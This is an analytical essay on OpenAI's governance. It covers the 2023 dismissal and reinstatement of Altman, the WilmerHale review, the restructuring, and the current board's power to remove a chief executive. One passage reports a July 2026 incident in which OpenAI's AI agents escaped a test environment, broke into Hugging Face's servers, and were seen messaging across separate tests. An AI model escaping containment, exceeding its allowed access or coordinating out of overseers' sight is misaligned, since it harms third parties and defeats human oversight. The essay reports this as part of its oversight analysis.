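The directors could have avoided their worst failures without telling Altman anything in advance. Before the vote, they could have secured Murati's commitment to serve as interim chief executive or found someone else, and written an account of what they had witnessed firsthand. On Friday afternoon, they could have given that account to the executives and Nadella. None of this required a longer inquiry or a different legal structure.

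More experienced directors would still have faced a popular founder who wanted his job back. Brockman and the three researchers who resigned on the Friday night would probably have left with him anyway. Thrive would have wanted to lower its price or withdraw. Microsoft would have had the same licence, the same computers and the same reason to hire any researchers who left.

A prepared board might therefore have kept Altman out, but OpenAI might have lost a few dozen of its best researchers and a large part of its $86 billion valuation. Investors and many of the staff would have spent months blaming the directors for those losses. Toner told the Wall Street Journal that the directors' goal had been "to strengthen OpenAI", as Fortune reported, but even a successful dismissal would almost certainly have weakened it in the short run.

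## The replacement board and the WilmerHale review

By Tuesday 21 November 2023, the directors had largely given up on keeping Altman out of OpenAI. They were bargaining over who would supervise him when he returned and whether anyone would investigate his conduct.

### What each side got

Altman's supporters began with broad demands. The staff's letter called on every director to resign, and press reports that weekend said his side also wanted the board to absolve him of wrongdoing. The directors wanted successors who could control Altman.

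The settlement gave Altman his job back, but the board did not clear him. He agreed to an inquiry and returned without a seat on the board. Brockman also returned without his seat or his position as chair. Giving up the seat was a real concession by Altman, because a vote would have let him help choose the rest of the board and decide how to respond to the inquiry's findings.

Toner and McCauley gave up their seats in exchange for a three-member board that included one of their allies and neither of the men they had removed. They also had a formal say in who replaced them. Taylor and Summers wrote, in the reply quoted in *OpenAI Helen Toner Speaks*, that the former board, including both women, had asked them to serve. But nearly all the staff were threatening to leave, so Toner and McCauley could not have held out for long against candidates Altman wanted.

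It is less obvious why D'Angelo stayed. He had signed the dismissal, and Altman had tried to get him off the board in April. But he had spent the weekend talking to Altman and Nadella about possible directors, so both sides were used to dealing with him. He was also the only member of the new board with first-hand knowledge of the case against Altman when the inquiry began, which probably mattered a lot to the departing directors. Altman told the staff he was excited to continue working with D'Angelo.

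Some terms of the deal were still unsettled when OpenAI announced it. Fortune (2023) reported the next day that D'Angelo was the only earlier director guaranteed a place, that talks about the other three were continuing, and that Altman had secured "a more favorable board". Another article in Fortune (2023), citing The Verge's sources, said the new board's three directors would choose a larger board, on which both Altman and Microsoft wanted seats. So Altman seems to have expected his absence from the board to be temporary.

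Microsoft's wishes were less clear. *Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance changes* (Jones, 2023) reports that on the Monday Nadella signalled a bigger role for Microsoft in OpenAI's governance but left open whether it would push for directors of its own. He has since said that Microsoft did not want a board seat, and the company got a non-voting observer.

### The texts about candidates

Altman spent much of that Tuesday texting Nadella and Kevin Scott about who should join the board, and Nadella later added Brad Smith to the thread. The first public version of the texts had most of the names blacked out. Lawyers introduced an unredacted copy when Nadella testified in May 2026, and GeekWire published the names.

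At first Altman was hopeful about a board of five. Nadella asked whether the plan was still Summers, one other person and "you three". Altman replied that Summers was confirmed and that the other places were undecided. If "you three" included Altman, he gave up his seat only in the last hours of the talks. The table lists the main candidates they discussed.

| Candidate | Background | Reaction in the thread |
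|---|---|---|
| Diane Greene | Former head of Google's cloud business | Nadella said no; Scott gave a "strong strong no" |
| Bing Gordon | Video-game executive; 14 years on Amazon's board | Scott suggested him, until Nadella pointed out the Amazon ties |
| Belinda Johnson | Former chief operating officer of Airbnb | Scott called her "great"; Nadella liked the message |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Former chief executive of the Gates Foundation | Nadella's own suggestion |
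| Ursula Burns | Former chief executive of Xerox | Nadella's own suggestion |
| Anne Sweeney | Former Disney television executive | Smith called her "solid, thoughtful, calm" |
| Leslie Kilgore | Former chief marketing officer of Netflix | Smith praised her and Scott agreed |
| Larry Summers | Economist and former US Treasury secretary | Smith thought him "too risky" |

Scott also suggested half a dozen other people, mostly from technology companies, and joked that he could quit Microsoft for six months and serve on the board himself. Nadella gave that a thumbs down.

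Nadella acknowledged in court that he had opposed Greene and Gordon because of their ties to companies that compete with Microsoft in AI. OpenAI could have had its own reasons to avoid them, since Google was also its rival and the old board's test for conflicts of interest might have ruled out someone close to Google. But Greene had already left Google, and Nadella's stated reason was about Microsoft's competitors. OpenAI's nonprofit, as a charity, had no duty to consider Microsoft's competitive interests when choosing people to protect its mission.

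Musk's lawyer also asked Nadella why none of the people he suggested for the board had a background in safety. Nadella answered that he hadn't thought safety was the problem. He wanted a board with "the right sort of maturity to make sure that OpenAI doesn't blow up". This was understandable after four days of crisis, though one would also expect it from OpenAI's largest investor.

Later that day Altman proposed the board that took over, made up of Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo. Altman would be chief executive only, and Taylor would handle the investigation. Smith objected to Summers, whom he considered smart "but so mercurial", and warned Altman, "Your future would be decided by Larry". Altman wrote that he would accept it, given his conversations with Summers and the current situation. He added, "it's bullshit but i want to save this", and asked whether the others could accept it too. Nadella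 asked if he could call Summers that night.

Musk's lawyers argued that the thread showed how much influence Microsoft had over a board on which it had no seat, and GeekWire described it as something close to a "shadow veto". Nadella testified that Altman had started the discussion. He also said the board could have ignored his suggestions, and legally it could have. According to The American Bazaar, Microsoft suggested 13 or 14 people and OpenAI initially chose none of them.

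The thread gives some support to both readings. Altman apparently suggested Greene, and there is no sign that he pursued the idea after Nadella and Scott objected. But Smith's objection to Summers failed, probably because Altman needed a board that the departing directors would also accept. Microsoft could therefore discourage Altman from proposing someone, but on the last day it did not stop a settlement he wanted.

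Altman's role raises more concern about the inquiry that followed than Microsoft's does. He was proposing the people who would investigate him, and he had discussed the arrangement with at least one of them beforehand. Smith's warning is some reassurance, because Smith would hardly have called Summers risky if he had expected Summers to do whatever Altman wanted.

### What WilmerHale examined

In messages that OpenAI published when Altman formally returned, Taylor promised the staff that an independent committee of the board would oversee a review of recent events. The committee consisted of Taylor and Summers, and sensibly did not include D'Angelo, who had helped to dismiss Altman and would be a witness. After interviewing several leading law firms, the committee chose Anjan Sahni and Hallie Levin of WilmerHale and hired the firm on 8 December 2023.

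WilmerHale reviewed the events surrounding Altman's dismissal as chief executive and the removal of Altman and Brockman from the board. It evaluated the complaints about management and governance that the old board had received, and other issues the firm identified itself. It interviewed dozens of people, including former directors, executives and the old board's advisers, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents, gathering far more evidence than the old directors had before they voted.

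The WilmerHale review took three months. On 8 March 2024, OpenAI announced that it was complete and published a summary of about 400 words.

| Question | What OpenAI published |
|---|---|
| Did the directors have the right to dismiss Altman? | Yes, they acted within their "broad discretion" |
| Did his conduct require them to? | No, it "did not mandate removal" |
| Did their announcement give their real reasons? | Yes, it was accurate about their decision and rationales |
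| Did they prepare properly? | They acted quickly, without a full inquiry, warning to key stakeholders or a hearing for Altman |
| Did they foresee the revolt? | No, they expected the dismissal to ease internal management problems |
| Did Altman mislead the board? | No finding |
| Was dismissing him a reasonable decision? | No finding |

According to the summary, the cause was a "breakdown in the relationship and loss of trust", not concern about safety, the pace of development, finances, or statements to investors, customers or business partners. The summary does not explain why the directors lost trust, and its account would be true whether the chief executive had lied to them or they had misjudged him.

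WilmerHale concluded that the reasons the old directors gave in their announcement were their actual reasons. This counts against theories that they were hiding a secret breakthrough or acting for a rival company. It does not establish that their accusation was correct, because they could have sincerely believed it and still been wrong.

Taylor went a little further than the summary, telling reporters that the review had also concluded that the old board "acted in good faith" (OODA Loop, *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors*, 2024). This finding is hard to reconcile with the claim by some of Altman's allies that the dismissal was a coup.

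### What "did not mandate removal" means

Suppose a company finds that a sales manager claimed $300 for a client dinner that never took place. It may dismiss her or keep her with a warning. If a lawyer then advises that her conduct did not mandate dismissal, he means that the company was free to choose the warning. She still made a false claim, and the company also had the right to dismiss her.

WilmerHale concluded that the old directors were allowed to remove Altman and that they were not obliged to. The new directors were therefore allowed to keep him. Neither of WilmerHale's conclusions implies that the allegations were false or that removing him was unjustified.

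Some press coverage lost this distinction. The headline of Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Altman Returns to Board After Probe Clears Him* (2024) suggests an acquittal, although the article begins more carefully, saying that Altman was cleared of wrongdoing "that would have mandated being fired". Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *OpenAI has ‘full confidence’ in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* reported both parts of the result.

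OpenAI did not publish the standard WilmerHale used to decide what would have required Altman's removal, so it is unclear how much the finding shows about his honesty. A commenter on Mowshowitz's post guessed that lying to the board would mandate removal, in which case the lawyers cannot have found that Altman lied to the board. Mowshowitz thinks directors should consider dismissing a chief executive who lies to them about something important, and must dismiss one who lies in order to control the board.

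McCauley's later testimony would have met Mowshowitz's standard, because she said that Altman had misquoted her while trying to have Toner removed. WilmerHale interviewed the former directors and presumably heard about this. It may have doubted her account, thought that Altman had honestly misunderstood her, or applied a more lenient standard.

A more lenient standard seems likely. OpenAI's 2016 bylaws do not list any conduct for which the board must dismiss an officer, so a lawyer could say that removal was mandatory only if keeping Altman would have breached the directors' duties to the charity. Theft or fraud might meet that test, but careless or evasive answers to the board probably would not. Even a few deliberate lies might not meet it if the directors believed OpenAI would collapse without him.

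For the same reason, the review gives the old directors only limited support. When a board may dismiss an officer without cause, almost any good-faith dismissal, even a foolish one, falls within its discretion.

The review is good evidence that Altman had not done something like embezzling money, but weak evidence about whether he misled the board. WilmerHale had 30,000 documents, so it would probably have found something like embezzlement, and it could hardly have written that such conduct did not mandate removal.

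Taylor and Summers claimed more for the review in their Economist reply, writing that its findings "rejected the idea that any kind of ai safety concern necessitated" replacing Altman. The sentence they quoted in support was about the old directors' motives. WilmerHale had found that safety concerns did not cause the decision, which is different from finding that no safety concern was serious enough to justify it. Marcus, like Mowshowitz, thought Taylor and Summers had avoided the charge about candour, and he called the core of their essay misdirection, deliberate or accidental.

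### A review without a public report

Farrow and Marantz reported in *The New Yorker* in April 2026 that OpenAI never released a written report, although many of its employees and executives had expected one. A full report may not exist. OODA Loop wrote that the lawyers submitted "their report" on the day of the announcement, but OpenAI's statement mentions only that WilmerHale briefed the committee several times on its progress and conclusions.

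Altman later recalled that the new directors had received oral briefings on the details, but a person involved in the matter disputed this. Taylor and Summers were the only directors on the committee, so if they did not pass on the details, directors who joined later were supervising Altman without knowing what the inquiry had found about his honesty. Summers resigned in November 2025, after the release of his correspondence with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, and Taylor is now the only committee member still on the board. Without a written report, later directors would have to rely on Taylor's memory and whatever WilmerHale kept.

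OpenAI had some good reasons not to publish everything. Witnesses may speak more freely if they know their colleagues won't read what they said. Opponents in a lawsuit may be able to demand a written report, and OpenAI had many potential opponents. A company that publishes a lawyer's conclusions may also lose the right to keep the supporting advice confidential.

These reasons do not explain why the summary addressed none of the specific allegations. WilmerHale could have checked documents to see whether the joint safety committee had approved three GPT-4 features or one, and OpenAI could have published the answer without exposing any witness. They could have done the same for the ownership of the Startup Fund. Instead, the public waited about two years for testimony in a lawsuit about something else.

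Protecting witnesses was also difficult. By the time WilmerHale began its interviews, Altman was chief executive again, and Murati and many of the other people who knew most about his conduct were working for him. OpenAI said "many" employees cooperated, but WilmerHale could not compel anyone to talk, and a witness who feared retaliation had a reason to be vague. WilmerHale may have allowed for this, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether it did.

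Some people doubted the WilmerHale review before it had produced any findings. Simon Gaugush, a lawyer quoted in late 2023, said that it "feels more like a showpiece" meant to restore the confidence of investors and employees, according to Carlton Fields' *Simon Gaugush Quoted in Bloomberg Law*. WilmerHale was then being criticized for coaching two university presidents before a congressional hearing that went badly. A review can reassure investors and still be honest, but the short summary of this one did little to address his criticism.

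### How independent the reviewers were

Altman had proposed both members of the committee in his texts to Microsoft. Taylor had been on the investors' list of possible directors since the first weekend. In his message to the staff when he returned, Altman thanked Taylor and Summers, along with Chesky and Hurd, for putting "their lives on hold" and doing "an incredible amount to support the mission". Chesky had been one of his closest advisers during the campaign to get him back. People would normally expect a judge to step aside if one party had thanked him in this way, though Altman may only have been being gracious, and Taylor and Summers must have talked to both sides as go-betweens.

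In their defence, Taylor and Summers stressed that the old board had invited them, that a respected firm had done the work, and that they had carefully considered what Toner and McCauley told the firm. Some of this is persuasive. OpenAI needed directors whom both sides would accept, and nobody could have imposed a neutral panel by Tuesday night. If Altman's agreement to a director disqualified that director, no settlement could have produced an independent board.

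In his 2025 deposition, Sutskever gave Taylor and Summers some support. When OpenAI's lawyer asked whether he had any reason to doubt their independence, he answered, "Nothing to my knowledge". He still stood by the accusation against Altman, so he had no obvious reason to flatter people who had taken Altman's side, though his financial ties to OpenAI gave him a reason not to attack them. When she asked about the integrity of the investigation, he said he had been too removed from it to judge, even though he had been interviewed for it. Sutskever, a well-placed critic of Altman, thus knew of nothing improper but did not vouch for the result.

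The committee recommended that the "full Board" endorse the decision to rehire Altman and Brockman. The board then consisted of Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo, two of whom had written the recommendation as members of the committee. Taylor announced that the directors had "unanimously concluded that Sam and Greg are the right leaders for OpenAI".

D'Angelo was part of that unanimity even though he had signed Altman's dismissal less than four months earlier and knew about several of the incidents at first hand. The WilmerHale review may have changed his mind about Altman, or he may equally still have believed that Altman had misled him but decided that OpenAI was better off with Altman.

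He had good reason to think so, because the new directors faced the same staff and investors as the old ones. Altman had been back at work for more than three months when they made their decision. If WilmerHale had told them that he had to go, they would have had to start a second crisis, with employees who had already threatened to leave. Taylor and Summers could have hoped for a different answer without being biased towards Altman, since even a truly independent committee would have felt the same pressure. Only outsiders with no responsibility for keeping OpenAI running, such as a state attorney general, could have escaped it.

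### Altman's return to the board

On the same day, OpenAI announced that Altman would rejoin the board after about 16 weeks without a seat. Brockman stayed on as president, but OpenAI did not give him a board seat.

Three others joined the board with Altman. Sue Desmond-Hellmann had run the Gates Foundation and sat on the board of the drug company Pfizer. Nicole Seligman had been general counsel of Sony and president of its entertainment business. Fidji Simo was chief executive of the grocery-delivery company Instacart. With Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo, the board now had seven members, and Altman was the only OpenAI executive among them. In November 2023, executives had held three of the six seats.

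Nadella had suggested Desmond-Hellmann in the text thread. Nobody has shown that his suggestion led to her appointment, and she was a natural choice for a charity that controlled a huge business, since she had run one of the world's largest charitable foundations. But less than four months after the settlement, the board had at least one director Microsoft had wanted.

In November 2023 Taylor had promised a board with experience ranging "from technology to safety to policy". OpenAI described the new directors' backgrounds as technology, nonprofit work and board governance, and did not mention AI safety. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI until the end of 2024, testified that she had worried that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who chairs the board's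 safety committee, joined later.

Her concern and Nadella's wish for "maturity" were about different weaknesses. People who had run large organisations were less likely than the old directors to mishandle a successor, a major investor or the press. But experience at Sony or Instacart would not help a director decide whether the chief executive was telling the truth about a model's safety review.

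The board also adopted new governance guidelines, a stricter conflict-of-interest policy and several new committees, including one on the mission. Perhaps the most useful change was a hotline through which employees and contractors could report problems anonymously. It gave the board something the old directors had largely lacked, a regular source of information that the chief executive did not control. It would have helped less with complaints like Murati's, because many of them concerned what Altman had told her in private, and he would have known at once who had reported it.

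## Whether the board could remove the chief executive today

The arrangement under which four directors dismissed Altman no longer exists, partly because of that dismissal. His removal and return "kicked off the company's effort to restructure", according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a plan that would have ended the charity's control of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, pressed for changes. The revised plan took effect on 28 October 2025 and kept the charity in control.

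The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI Group PBC, which runs the business. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' interests. Altman is chief executive of OpenAI Group and sits on both boards.

### The Foundation's legal power

OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) gives the Foundation's board the "sole power and authority" to appoint the company's directors. The board can also remove directors, but this power is not exclusive. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by campaigners who had opposed the original plan, the company's certificate of incorporation also lets other shareholders remove directors by a two-thirds vote. Those shareholders may remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

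The Foundation's powers come from a special class of shares, Class N, so they do not depend on how much of the company it owns. When the restructuring closed, it owned a 26% stake worth about $130 billion. In March 2026 the company raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. If all of that money bought new shares, the earlier shareholders now own about 86% of the company ($730 billion of $852 billion). On that assumption, Not For Private Gain (2026) puts the Foundation's stake at about 22%, or $190 billion.

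The California agreement does not cover who appoints the chief executive. Under Delaware law a company's board normally chooses its officers, so the PBC's directors presumably make that appointment. OpenAI's *Our structure* is consistent with this, since it states that the Foundation "can replace directors at any time" but mentions no right to choose the chief executive. The charity's board dismissed Altman directly in 2023, but the Foundation would now have to act through the PBC's board.

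The change also affects what the directors may consider. As directors of the Foundation, they owe their duty to the charity, its mission and the public. As directors of the company, they may consider only the mission in safety and security decisions, but must also weigh shareholders' financial interests in other decisions. If the company's board dismissed Altman for a lack of candour, as the 2023 directors did, it would have to weigh those interests. If it dismissed him for misreporting a safety review, it could argue that only the mission mattered, although OpenAI has not said publicly how it defines "safety and security".

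Shareholders might sue either way. Delaware law gives directors of a public benefit corporation considerable protection when they balance these interests in an informed and disinterested way, so the board would be much safer if it interviewed the witnesses first.

The attorneys general probably could not delay a dismissal. California requires 21 days' notice before the Foundation agrees to a change of control, a change to the company's mission or a reduction in the Foundation's Class N rights, but not before it replaces a director. The campaigners argue that the attorneys general could step in if the Foundation kept company directors who were undermining the mission. According to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*, both attorneys general reserved the right to go to court over disputes about the conditions.

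### From a loss of confidence to a dismissal

After Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the Foundation's board in September 2026, it had eleven members and the company's board had nine. If a majority of all members is enough to decide, five company directors who stopped believing what Altman told them could dismiss him at a meeting and name a successor.

If only four of the company's directors wanted to remove Altman as chief executive, they could turn to the Foundation's board. Two of its directors, Christiano and Zico Kolter, do not vote on the company's board. With their support, the four would have six of the Foundation board's eleven votes. They could then replace Altman on the company's board with someone who agreed with them, which would give them the fifth vote they needed to remove him as chief executive.

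| Foundation board | Members | Members not on the company's board | Majority | Company directors needed, if the others agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before Christiano joined | 10 | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| After he joined | 11 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| If an existing director also left the company's board | 11 | 3 | 6 | 3 |

Before Christiano's appointment, the Foundation route required as many company directors as a direct vote, so it was of little use to a minority. The bottom row may be what California intended. Its agreement requires that, within a year of the restructuring, "at least one current" Foundation director besides Kolter serve only on the Foundation's board. Christiano was not a director in October 2025, so on a strict reading one of the directors serving then would have to leave the company's board. His appointment does satisfy Delaware's condition, which the Delaware Department of Justice's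 *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes as requiring two Foundation directors who are not on the company's board.

Any of this would be difficult to do without Altman's knowledge. Directors normally receive notice of board meetings, and under Delaware law a company's directors can act in writing only if all of them consent. The Foundation could remove Altman from the company's board first, as its predecessor apparently did in 2023, but he also sits on the Foundation's board. A secret vote there would depend on whether its bylaws still let a majority act by written consent.

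The legal route to removing the chief executive is therefore longer than in 2023, but a single director can no longer block it. In 2023 any one of the four signers could have stopped the dismissal, whereas now the votes of five of the eight other company directors are enough. The directors would find it harder to keep their plans secret, though secrecy is also less necessary now.

### Who the directors are

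Most of the directors who took over in March 2024 are still on the board. Summers has resigned, and Fidji Simo, who joined OpenAI's management in 2025, is no longer a director. The last column of the table is based on the business ties that Not For Private Gain listed in September 2026, shortly before Christiano joined.

| Director | On the board since | Background | Tie to OpenAI's business |
|---|---|---|---|
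| Bret Taylor (chair) | November 2023 | Former co-chief executive of Salesforce | Runs Sierra, which builds chatbots on OpenAI's models |
| Adam D'Angelo | 2018 | Chief executive of Quora | Quora's Poe is a major customer |
| Sam Altman | March 2024 (returned) | Chief executive of OpenAI | Invests in OpenAI's partners and suppliers |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | March 2024 | Former head of the Gates Foundation | None listed |
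| Nicole Seligman | March 2024 | Former general counsel of Sony | None listed |
| Paul Nakasone | June 2024 | Retired US Army general | None listed |
| Zico Kolter | August 2024 | Machine-learning professor | None listed |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | January 2025 | Infrastructure investor | His firm is a partner in a $30 billion AI data-centre fund |
| David Vélez | July 2026 | Head of the digital bank Nubank | Nubank is a customer |
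| Robin Vince | July 2026 | Head of the bank BNY | BNY is a customer |
| Paul Christiano | September 2026 | AI alignment researcher | Led alignment research at OpenAI, 2017–2021 |

Altman is the only executive on the company's board, whereas the 2023 board also included Brockman, who would almost certainly have voted with him. But only three of the nine directors have no listed business tie, so a vote to dismiss Altman would need at least two directors with such ties. Those ties might make a director cautious, though they do not make anyone dependent on Altman personally. BNY could keep buying OpenAI's products whoever ran the company, and D'Angelo signed the 2023 dismissal even though Quora was already a customer. The California agreement requires a majority of the company's directors to be independent, but lets the board decide whether a director's interests compromise their judgement.

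Nine people sit on both boards. OpenAI says the overlap is meant to avoid "fragmented governance", and it does prevent the two boards from fighting over a dismissal. But if most of the nine support Altman, the Foundation has only two other directors who could take a fresh view. Before Christiano joined, Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, an article in an AI policy newsletter, described the Foundation's directors as largely deferring to Altman.

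### What they can find out

The directors' main source of independent information is the Safety and Security Committee. Altman was a member when the board created the committee in May 2024 (OpenAI, 2024), so he was helping to oversee his own decisions until he left that September. Kolter now chairs the committee, which belongs to the Foundation and can stop the company from releasing a model. He may attend all the company's board and committee meetings, and he receives the same information as its directors.

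The committee has used its power to delay releases. Kolter testified in Musk v. Altman that it had formally asked for two models to be delayed, and that its requests for more information had held up others. He said nobody had pushed back. This partly answers Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen, who had called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025)). The power to delay releases also lets directors who doubt a safety report act without dismissing the chief executive. The 2023 board could have delayed a release too, but it had no committee that routinely reviewed models first.

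However, the committee's members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee had its own staff. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, apparently for grants and general operations, and still had no chief executive that September. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". A lawyer from OpenAI's business signed the agreement with California on the charity's behalf, but directors preparing to dismiss Altman would need a lawyer who did not work for him.

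The Foundation's directors could probably get staff if they asked. The company must give the Foundation the people and resources it reasonably needs for its mission, free of charge, and if the two disagree about how much, the Foundation's board decides. Directors could use this right to set up a small permanent team that checked safety reports and reviewed the chief executive every year.

An incident in July 2026 showed how much directors could miss even with an honest chief executive. OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI took a week to realise its own models were responsible. As early as May, some staff had seen agents from separate tests exchanging messages but had not grasped what it meant. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether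 those staff told the committee.

Christiano's appointment should help with this kind of problem. He led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and has since evaluated advanced models for the US government. The 2023 directors considered him for the board during their long deadlock with Altman over new members. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic, irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three. He wrote that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge the company by behaviour and results they could verify.

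He could judge much better than Toner or McCauley whether a claim about a model was plausible. However, he is only a non-voting observer on the company's board, according to the OpenAI Foundation. His expertise also would not have helped much in assessing what Altman told Murati in private or said about McCauley's opinion of Toner. The directors are better informed on technical matters than they were in 2023, which makes a justified removal easier, but they still rely on the chief executive's colleagues to tell them how he treats them.

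### Whether staff would come forward

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, around the start of October 2026. Korbak and Balesni had worked on its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, an outside group OpenAI had brought in to examine what happened.

OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that an investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct but gave no specifics.

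*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports the researchers' separate explanations for their firing. Korbak said OpenAI told him in person, but not in writing, that it had fired him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said OpenAI had faulted her for getting into an executive's email. She had received access for recruiting, asked IT to remove it, and reported herself within minutes of accidentally opening a sensitive message. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety above its short-term corporate interests.

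On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published a letter to the board's safety committee and two other oversight groups. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they denied leaking a story about OpenAI's models to the press and said they did not believe they had gone beyond their jobs in dealing with outsiders. Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI systems monitorable, "in coordination and discussion with board members" and senior executives. The three also mentioned rumours about a shared "board-level memo". They considered this allegation mistaken and said nobody had put it to them.

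It is impossible to say who is right without the evidence. A company may fire people for mishandling confidential information, and it may have good reasons not to publish the details. None of the three says OpenAI fired them for complaining to a director. The case is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI punishes people who report to the board.

OpenAI's recent dismissal of three people over sensitive information could still discourage executives from doing what Murati and Sutskever did in 2023, when they collected screenshots of internal messages and passed them to directors. OpenAI has not said publicly what the three people did. Korbak and colleagues say their former coworkers have become afraid to speak. They have an interest in saying so, but any sudden dismissal that nobody fully explains is likely to have that effect.

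The law offers some protection to staff who report concerns. Charlie Bullock, a policy specialist at the research group LawAI, said that California protects whistleblowers who go to the government or report inside their company, but not those who go to private outsiders or the press (Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*). Going to a director would normally count as reporting inside the company. But whistleblower laws mostly cover suspected lawbreaking and serious dangers, and a complaint that the chief executive told two colleagues different things may be neither. California's attorney general has also sent OpenAI an investigative subpoena about cybersecurity incidents, so staff can talk to an official with legal powers about that subject.

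Employees have more formal ways to report concerns than in 2023, including the anonymous hotline set up in 2024, but since October 2026 they are probably less confident about using them. That loss of confidence makes it harder to remove a chief executive based on a case like Murati's, which depended on private conversations.

### What a dismissal would cost the staff and the charity

In March 2026, OpenAI was valued at almost ten times the $86 billion valuation that investors were offering in November 2023. Staff also now own ordinary shares, so their returns are no longer capped.

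Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, told employees in August 2026 that the company would be public in 2027 or sooner. The months before a listing would be an especially bad time to dismiss Altman, because employees would again be close to a very large payout.

After a listing, once the usual ban on early sales had ended, employees could sell their shares to anyone, so no single investor could do what Thrive did and make the payout depend on Altman's return. Employees who had already sold shares and invested the money more widely would have less to fear from his removal. But everyone would see the share price fall within minutes of the announcement. Removing him will probably be harder than in 2023 until the listing, and perhaps a little easier some time after it.

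However, the staff do not all agree. Korbak and colleagues report that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition in 2026 calling for ways to pace AI development. Employees who want the company to be able to slow down might listen to a board that said Altman had misled it about safety, but the board would have to say so clearly on the day it removed him.

The charity also has much more money at stake now. In 2023 press reports put its share of the business at about 2%, or $1.7 billion at the tender price, along with a right to profits above the investors' caps. If the dismissal had cut OpenAI's value by a third, that share would have lost around $600 million. The same fall today would cost the charity about $63 billion. It also holds a warrant, which gives it a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Even directors who cared only about the mission would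 have to consider how much good that money could do, so they have a stronger reason than the 2023 board had to hesitate before removing the chief executive.

### Microsoft's weaker hold

Microsoft owned about 27% of the company when the restructuring closed. If Microsoft bought none of the new shares in March 2026, it now owns about 23%. As a shareholder, it can vote to remove directors, which it could not do in 2023.

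Shareholders' power to remove directors is limited. If votes follow ownership, shareholders other than Microsoft and the Foundation have about 55%, well short of the two-thirds needed. To remove a director against the Foundation's wishes, they would need Microsoft's votes, and Microsoft would need most of theirs. If the board dismissed Altman, these shareholders and Microsoft could together remove three of the nine company directors in a year, but the Foundation would choose the replacements, and shareholders could not vote to reinstate him.

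Microsoft has lost much of its practical leverage because its contracts no longer require OpenAI to use only Microsoft's cloud. The directors have also lost some fairly theoretical leverage because, according to Not For Private Gain, Microsoft's licence no longer excludes AGI. With that licence, Microsoft could again offer jobs to OpenAI's researchers. On balance, Microsoft's position makes removing the chief executive easier than in 2023, but it could still make a staff revolt more dangerous.

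### The case for experienced directors

The most hopeful argument about today's board is that its members know how to remove a chief executive. Seligman has been the top lawyer at a large company and would know how to run an inquiry that stood up in court. Taylor, Vélez and Vince have all run big businesses and could talk to a major investor before an announcement without sounding evasive. The board would almost certainly make sure that an interim chief executive would defend the decision before appointing her.

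They would also be more believable. In 2023 Altman's allies could blame the dismissal on people who feared AI. It would be hard to describe the head of BNY or an investor in data centres that way. If those two told shareholders that Altman had given them false information, many shareholders would want to know what the information was before asking for him back. Christiano and Kolter could have the same effect on researchers, who might not care what a banker thought of a safety test.

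All this makes it easier for the directors to remove Altman if they decide to, though the same experience may make them slower to decide. People who have run large companies tend to know how much damage a leadership crisis does, and they may be more inclined to forgive a chief executive who tells different people different things. Kolter's committee has shown that it can delay a model, but a delay lasts weeks and leaves Altman in his job. D'Angelo is the only current board member who has voted to dismiss Altman, and he later voted to keep him.
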